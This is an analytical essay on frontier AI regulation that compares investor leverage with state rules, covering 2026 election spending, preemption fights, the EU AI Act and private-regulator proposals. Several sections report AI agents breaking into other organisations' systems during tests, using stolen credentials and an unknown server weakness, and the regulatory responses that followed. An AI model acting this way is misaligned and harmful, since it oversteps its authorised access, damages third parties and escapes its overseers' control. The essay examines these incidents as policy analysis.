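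4. Many startups build on open models. If developers stop releasing them, startups will have to rent models from a few large companies.
5. Large developers know this, and some support safety rules because the rules would keep rivals out.

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a version of the argument that rules meant to protect the public would leave a powerful technology in fewer hands. He compared AI executives who call for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition.

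Some evidence supports the claim about fixed costs. Europe's data protection law applies to firms of nearly every size. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after it took effect in 2018, websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers, and smaller suppliers lost more ground than Google. The worry about open models also had a basis in SB 1047, whose duty of care extended to altered versions of a model. That duty would have been harder to meet for a developer that had published its weights than for one that kept them private.

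The claim about large developers' motives is weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if the bill would have protected them from competition. Anthropic gave it qualified support, and in October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor then serving as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic might want such rules because it could gain if its rivals had to match its spending on safety, because its leaders believe what they say about the danger, or for both reasons.

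Critics reply that those making this argument profit from light rules. Andreessen Horowitz, the best-known defender of small firms, has billions of dollars in AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and is also an investor in OpenAI, one of the largest. Safety rules would cost its companies money now, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A firm in that position would probably oppose the rules even if they were worth having, so its opposition is weak evidence that they aren't.

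This is a good reason to check the investors' figures, but it doesn't make their premises false. The same applies to Anthropic's advocacy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

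### Whom the laws cover

The investors' case predicts that safety laws will burden small firms, and the texts of the laws allow a partial check.

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
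| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, and takes effect in January 2027 | After amendment, much the same companies as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, rules on the most capable general models | In force | Presumed to apply above 10^25 operations, whatever the company's size |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect | Developers and users of "high-risk" software, such as hiring tools, with limited relief for small firms |
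| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |

The American laws aimed at frontier models exempt almost every startup. A company with 30 employees that builds a product on another company's model has no duties under SB 53. SB 1047 had a similar exemption, so the claim that it would have directly burdened ordinary startups was wrong, though they could have lost access to open models. If anything, these laws slightly favour small firms, because only their largest competitors bear the heavier costs.

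The thresholds could exempt too much. Safe Superintelligence, which has had no product to sell, would have fallen below a $500 million revenue threshold, so it could train a very capable model and still avoid the heavier duties in California and New York.

The investors' argument applies better to broader laws. Colorado's original act would have covered many ordinary companies that only used AI to make decisions about people. Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over it, and before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important requirements for safety and testing. Europe's computing threshold is a tenth of California's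 and does not depend on revenue, so its law would cover a young company that trained a large model.

A separate complaint is the number of state laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. At a debate on 1 December 2026, its president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. His main example was that some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That conflict is real but unrelated to training frontier models, for which the two large states with laws in place have adopted very similar thresholds.

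### Leading the Future and its rivals

In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to filings reviewed in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). By June 2026 gifts tied to Andreessen Horowitz totalled $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), which presumably includes money from the firm as well as its founders. OpenAI says it is independent of the network.

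The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz partly funded and that helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Both groups spend on candidates in both parties, and their advertisements usually don't mention the donors' main concern. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* describes messages to Democrats about standing up to President Trump and to Republicans about his endorsement. Voters who choose a candidate after seeing these advertisements haven't expressed a view on AI law, even if the candidate later votes as the donors hoped.

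Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections and that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Such a ban has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees money for campaigning. The pro-regulation side's main funder is thus a developer, while the other side depends mostly on a venture firm and an OpenAI executive. A smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose groups like Leading the Future.

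The main contests went as follows. The sums are Sataua's, except for the Illinois figure, which comes from Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
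| Illinois' 8th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| South Carolina, Senate | A Leading the Future arm and an allied committee spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st District, House | Leading the Future spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District, House | Leading the Future spent $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First spent $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
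| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores was the main target because he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. The two networks spent more on him than on anyone else, and by Sledge's count he accounted for about two-fifths of their spending on primaries.

### What the spending achieved

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, with two races still uncalled at the time, while Public First won with 10 of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. A committee that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance should expect 42 winners even if its money changed nothing.

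The defeat of Bores is the network's best-known success, but not a clear one. He was far from the front of a crowded field when Leading the Future attacked him in November 2025, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack helped him. Just before the vote, NEPM's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) found that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised his profile. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Lasher may therefore vote on AI law much as Bores would have. Public First also failed to win the seat, although it spent $15 million, nearly twice as much as its opponents.

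Leading the Future lost some support because of the race. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in October and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again.

Some candidates the network helped may not vote as its donors wish. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, won a House seat and called for federal guardrails.

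The losses are also poor evidence. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, and her opponent attacked her industry support, calling her "Data Center Darline". But The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters. She might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. In the autumn both networks largely withdrew from competitive races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and the observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become.

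Campaign spending can also influence legislators through fear, even when it doesn't change an election result. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and a count of races won and lost would miss that. The crypto industry's spending may have had a similar effect on Sherrod Brown, a longtime critic of the industry. He returned to the Senate in November 2026 despite $64 million of crypto money against him, $56.5 million of it from Fairshake, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. But during the campaign he had conceded that crypto had a role in the economy. Fairshake may have changed his position by beating him in 2024, or he may have wanted the votes of people who own crypto.

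Public First could also be a deterrent. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI act, won a House seat with its help. So did Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California bill that investors helped to stop. Public First's help included a $3 million transfer to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### The push to override state laws

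Leading the Future's main policy aim is federal preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. Preemption could replace strong state rules with equally strong national ones, but most proposals so far would have replaced them with weak rules or none.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt in November, which also produced no law. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

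In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some state laws as already overridden. None of these measures was a statute, and privacy groups argue that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state's law without Congress.

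The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, is narrower. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would make the bill a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. This would be a defeat for investors who wanted a single light standard.

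The election made their defeat more likely but not certain. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Opponents of new federal rules therefore need far fewer allies than supporters do. But blocking federal bills leaves state laws in place, so investors who want to remove those laws still have to get a bill through Congress or win in court.

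### Venture investors in federal posts

Sacks joined the administration as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded. He did so as a special government employee, a status that allows a private citizen to work for the government for up to 130 days a year. The White House waived ethics restrictions that would have stopped him from working on matters affecting his investments.

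He sold some holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but according to Michigan Public (2025), he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". In September, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking how many days he had worked, because staying past the limit would have extended his power over companies he had invested in.

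The December executive order instructed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft the legislative framework that followed in March. Sacks left his post within a week of its publication and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council. He promised to keep helping to advance the framework, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who helped shape the administration's AI action plan, stayed a few months longer. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reports that Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June and start an outside institution on AI policy.

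This is closer to capture than anything in the elections. An active venture investor helped write national policy on an industry in which his firm held hundreds of stakes, and that policy matched what other venture investors were paying to promote. But it's hard to show that his investments were the reason for it. Republican leaders in Congress had tried to override state laws before he got the drafting job, and Trump probably wanted light rules anyway. The 99 to 1 vote is strong evidence that the Senate, at least, wasn't captured on this question.

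Calling this "capture" also overlooks a division within the industry. The government that adopted the investors' framework spent much of 2026 in conflict with Anthropic over military use of its models, so any help the White House gave AI firms was very uneven.

### Joe Lonsdale against Anthropic's policy

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and the venture firm 8VC, owns Anthropic stock but publicly opposes the company's position on regulation. Common Dreams lists him among the principal backers of the political network Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave about $40 million to the nonprofit arm of a rival network.

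His case is evidence against treating a developer and its investors as a single interest. He is an investor in Anthropic who spends money opposing its lobbying, which campaigners on one side sometimes describe as its investors' attempt to shut out competitors. He may think strict rules would hurt Anthropic, or he may stand to lose more through his other companies than he would gain on his Anthropic shares. He may also oppose the rules on principle, whatever their effect on his wealth. The same explanations are possible for Midha, who campaigned against SB 1047 while he held a stake in Anthropic.

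Lonsdale has almost no power to get his way inside Anthropic, because the founders and the trust control the votes. He can try to influence the company through politics, but only indirectly. A weak national law would relieve Anthropic of legal duties but would not force it to test less or release sooner, since a developer can always do more than the law requires. The pressure to cut back would come from rivals that did only the minimum and reached customers first.

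Anthropic's stock-market listing will probably produce more owners in his position. An index fund that holds Anthropic will usually also hold Nvidia, Amazon and hundreds of companies that use AI. A safety law that Anthropic wants might cost the fund more through those holdings than it earns the fund through Anthropic.

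## Investor influence and state regulation compared

Investors and governments have both tried to change how frontier developers behave. SoftBank made $20 billion in funding conditional on OpenAI's restructuring, and two state attorneys general would not let the restructuring proceed until OpenAI changed parts of the plan. Both had leverage because of OpenAI's particular circumstances, since few developers need SoftBank's money and only a charity has to satisfy an attorney general in this way. Governments have also adopted general rules for frontier developers, and European officials gained the power to enforce the strongest of these in August 2026. That summer, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which gave investors and regulators the same events to respond to.

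### The laws in force

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office now handles the cases. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a company also risks a fine if it ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

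The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | 10^25 operations (presumed) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
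| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | None in the act | None in the act |

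The EU could fine a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover up to $1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about ten minutes of that company's turnover. California also defines reportable incidents narrowly. The definition mainly covers deaths or injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model or from theft of the model's weights, along with cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. An agent that steals another company's passwords without injuring anyone may not count.

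### Eight points of comparison

| | Investor influence | State regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of authority | A contract, a vote, or money and computing that the developer needs | A statute |
| Developers covered | Those that want the investor's money, chips or cloud services | Every developer that meets the legal definition |
| Access to information | Whatever the contract or a board seat provides | In the EU, documents, source code and model weights on demand |
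| Standard applied | Anything lawful that the two sides agree | Duties that legislators wrote in advance |
| Penalties | Loss of money, a supplier or a vote | Fines and, in the EU, removal from the market |
| Speed | Fast when a payment is due | Usually months, but officials can give urgent orders |
| Right of appeal | Only for breach of a contract or of directors' duties | A chance to reply, then a court |
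| Whose interests count | The investor's own, and those of the people whose money it manages | The public's, as legislators and officials see them |

Investors have authority only over developers that want something from them. Google and Meta can pay for frontier models with money from their other businesses, so venture funds cannot influence them by withholding money, but the AI Act applies to both if they offer the models in Europe. Investors also have authority over some developers that the laws barely affect. A laboratory with no product to sell avoids the heavier American duties, and probably the European ones too, but it depends on its investors to pay its staff.

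European officials have a right to far more information than investors usually get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights, its source code and the systems that run it, with any level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the examiners did. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for access, according to the Commission's official summary, *Article 92*. Investors in the published AI deals got only accounts, notice of important decisions and sometimes a seat in the boardroom. But the Commission has hardly begun to use its powers. On 4 December 2026 its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI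 Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

Investors are freer than regulators to choose the standards they apply. A fund could make an instalment depend on a test no legislature has considered, then drop the demand a week later. The Commission can issue an emergency order keeping a model off the market before it opens a case, but only if it has initial evidence that the company broke the law and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These conditions protect developers from arbitrary orders, but they could also leave officials without an urgent remedy for a danger the law's drafters didn't foresee.

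A large investor can threaten a developer with a bigger loss than a regulator can. SoftBank's condition put $20 billion at stake, and the EU could impose a fine of that size only on a company with at least about $670 billion in yearly turnover. But withholding money also hurts the investor, whereas the Commission loses no money when it fines a developer, though it may face political consequences. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

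Regulators usually act more slowly than investors. A company must have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined. But states can move very quickly. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company switched them off for every customer. No investor has publicly done anything comparable.

The delay exists partly to protect the developer. A company accused under the AI Act can see the evidence against it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Anthropic used similar protections in America to get one of the Pentagon's two designations struck down. A developer whose investor declines to join the next round has no such remedy, because the investor doesn't have to give a reason. Outsiders have even less standing in a private contract, whereas under the AI Act a business that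 builds on someone else's model can at least complain to the Commission.

### Who responded to the 2026 break-ins

Hugging Face, a victim of the best-known break-in, was the first to notice it, detecting an intrusion into its data-processing systems in mid-July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

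Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model also got into another company's systems while the security startup Irregular was testing it. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration". Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

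European officials started early but worked slowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the act (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Accounts differ on when it first asked about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a 14 October Euronews report that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said those requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring in general. She told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI's announcement.

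Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, a stricter duty to report wouldn't have been enough.

The legal basis for acting is also uncertain. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, but the AI Act exempts some research activity, and the agents escaped during tests. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico) reports that a Commission official said the act does not apply during testing but does if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. On that reading, officials could punish an escape afterwards but would have little say over the test that allowed it. People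 familiar with the matter described a broader theory to Bloomberg, that the break-ins show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January.

### OpenAI's shelved model and its unfinished round

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model. KTVU attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and reports the company's explanation that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that the model had failed an internal safety assessment. The decision probably reflects staff influence, supported by OpenAI's own test results. No investor or regulator is on record as having requested the halt.

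OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, in a funding round that Bloomberg's sources described as a bridge to a later stock-market listing. Sam Altman told Bloomberg Television that OpenAI would not list in 2026. He said the company had to adjust to its models' new abilities and wanted to make the necessary decisions without the pressures on a public company. His remark is the most direct evidence in this sequence about shareholders and safety, because it implies that he expected public shareholders to make careful decisions harder, but it is also a flattering reason to give for a postponement.

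By the end of October, some investors had cut their commitments and OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target to about $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI received about $11 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls* (2026), a summary of a later Financial Times article on the business site Under30CEO, reports that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and now expected to go public in the first half of 2027.

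Dina places the investors' cuts in a wider sell-off of AI stocks, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value* cites worries about spending on data centres and possible obstacles to building them after the midterm elections. The reporting does not suggest that investors were punishing OpenAI for its break-ins or for holding back a product. No published term of the round concerns safety. The investors who cut back had leverage because OpenAI needed their money, but there is no sign that they used it to press for any particular conduct.

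### Anthropic's delay and the call for a blocking power

Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

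*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause doesn't cover everything, since the company had released two updated models on 9 November. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

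*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. The company alone decides when its security is good enough. The post concedes that Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. Investor protection law therefore played part of the role of a safety regulator by giving outsiders a reason to believe that Anthropic had moved the date, though it didn't show whether the extra weeks were enough.

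Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show whether shareholders liked the delay, which the company had chosen before it went public.

In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let officials stop developers, including his own company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. As Diario TI describes the proposal, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or the use of a model inside the company. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days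 before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Amodei would have a qualified agency set the capability thresholds and proposes no values himself.

Anthropic's CEO had already said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so the break-ins disclosed in July didn't give him the idea. But a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to Congress in the autumn was much weaker. Under the draft, as Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas the essay says that states should be free to go further in most areas. Two days after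 the press reported the draft, an Anthropic policy lead promised to change the provision on state rules. Legislators will have to wait for an actual bill before they can judge Anthropic by what it supports.

The effects so far differ by group:

| Group | First recorded response | Known effect on developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Disclosures from 21 July | A shelved model, a delayed training run and paused releases |
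| Staff | Safety concerns at OpenAI, by 28 September | Probably helped to stop the rollout |
| Press | Questions to Google, by 18 September | Google disclosed three break-ins |
| EU officials | Requests for information from 24 August | Written answers, but no order or fine by 4 December |
| Investors | Smaller commitments to OpenAI, reported on 31 October | A smaller funding round, with no known change in safety practice |

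The companies' own decisions therefore had the largest visible effect, though the companies can reverse them at any time. They made those decisions while expecting legislation, so some of their caution may have been a response to the state, even though no official had ordered it.

### Could investors do the regulator's work?

Some people would rather rely on investors than on officials. The case for doing so needs four premises:

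1. Frontier developers always need more money.
2. Their investors can see how dangerous a model is.
3. Investors want the danger reduced.
4. Investors can act together, so that a developer can't turn to someone less demanding.

If all four conditions held, investors could demand everything a regulator demands and get it sooner, without waiting for a legislature. If any one failed, either nobody would make the demand or the developer could safely refuse it.

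OpenAI needed money in the autumn of 2026, and young laboratories with no sales need it too. Anthropic needed it much less, because it already had enough for years of spending before it raised another $81 billion in its listing. Dependence on investors also tends to fade as models become more dangerous. A developer depends most on investors when it is young and its models are usually modest. By the time its models can break into other companies' servers, it may have large revenues or a stock-market listing. OpenAI is the important exception, because it was still asking private investors for tens of billions of dollars when it reached that stage.

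Investors could not have foreseen the break-ins. Anthropic discovered its own only by searching its records, and Google's did not become public for about four months. A director might have heard sooner, but most investors have no representative on the board. Investors can learn more when the law requires disclosure, as with Anthropic's prospectus, but then they depend on the regulation they are supposed to replace.

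Investors have reason to want precautions that protect their own money, and much less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers. Amodei makes a related point about developers in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He also believes in a race to the top, in which good practice at one company forces others to copy it. But the pressure he describes in the November essay comes mostly from job candidates, who tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and sometimes from customers and the media. He doesn't mention investors as a source of this pressure.

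Acting together may be the hardest part for investors. If ten funds agree to invest in a developer only after an outside laboratory tests its models, an eleventh can offer the same money without that condition and get a larger stake. Investors who own stock in competing developers are best placed to solve this, since they could set the same condition for each. Newcomer spoke in November to investors who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic and were considering investing more in each. There is no public sign that any of them tried to set such a condition.

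Large investors that act together can also be sued. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their holdings in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A group of funds that jointly told AI developers to slow down might face a similar claim. A legislature can impose the same rule on every developer without that risk.

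Regulation rests on weak assumptions too. The Commission also learned of some break-ins from newspapers, and it is unclear whether it has power over models still in testing. Governments don't always want less risk either. The Pentagon, for example, demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions. But legislators can fix some of these weaknesses by widening a definition, hiring testers or extending a law to internal use. The only way to change what investors want is to change what a disaster would cost them.

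### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2026), an article by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, combines the two kinds of power. Hadfield and Clark describe a technical deficit, in which legislators struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements for AI. Governments therefore leave much of the detail to industry standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit because private groups then make choices about values that voters should control.

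Under their proposal, the government chooses an outcome, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private companies then apply for licences to regulate. They must show the government that their methods achieve the outcome, and the government audits them afterwards. Every company in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The private regulators compete to develop better methods, such as software that constantly samples a bank's transactions. They could also operate in many countries, with a licence from each.

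Hadfield and Clark's proposal gives investors a useful role, since they could fund the regulators. It also avoids a weakness of voluntary pledges, because a developer has to hire a regulator whether or not its investors care. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that the proposal suits every circumstance, and frontier AI is a difficult case. A government can compare regulators by counting accidents or fraudulent payments, but not by counting the AI catastrophes they prevented if there have been none.

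The other difficulty is that developers would choose and pay their own regulators, which creates the same conflict of interest that testing companies face. Suppose a private regulator has three frontier developers as clients, each paying $20 million a year, and finds a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, it loses that client, but if it stays quiet and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $60 million. Looking only at that year's revenue, it does better by staying quiet unless the government has at least a one in three chance of catching it. With twelve clients paying the same fee, that threshold falls to one in twelve. Frontier AI has few developers, so the government would need to audit these regulators unusually well, or else stop clients from leaving a regulator that has just criticised them.

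Shipping has long used a similar system. Shipowners pay private classification societies to inspect their ships, and governments authorise the same societies to carry out legally required inspections. Insurers and lenders commonly require a society's certificate, which gives them real power over shipowners because a ship without one is hard to insure. But the tanker Erika held a valid certificate when it broke up off Brittany in 1999, and French courts later found the Italian society that had issued the certificate partly responsible.

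The EU's rules for its outside experts address part of this conflict. When the Commission appoints someone to examine a model, it must consider whether that person shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months. A similar test for private regulators would have to cover their investors. Sequoia and Coatue, for example, back both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have a conflict of interest if they also invested in a company that regulated those developers.

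### Auditors and standards without a regulator

No licensing authority backs the arrangements that AI companies are now setting up. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it commits no offence. But investors might still ask for the auditor's report before they pay the next instalment of their investment.

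Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight, which could start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body could write technical standards faster than a legislature, and the three companies know the subject well. But they would write the standards that apply to themselves, which would reproduce the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe.

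Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, are further along. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company may have had good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or security. But Anthropic decides how much the public sees and can end the arrangement, whereas a developer that refused the European Commission comparable access would risk a fine.

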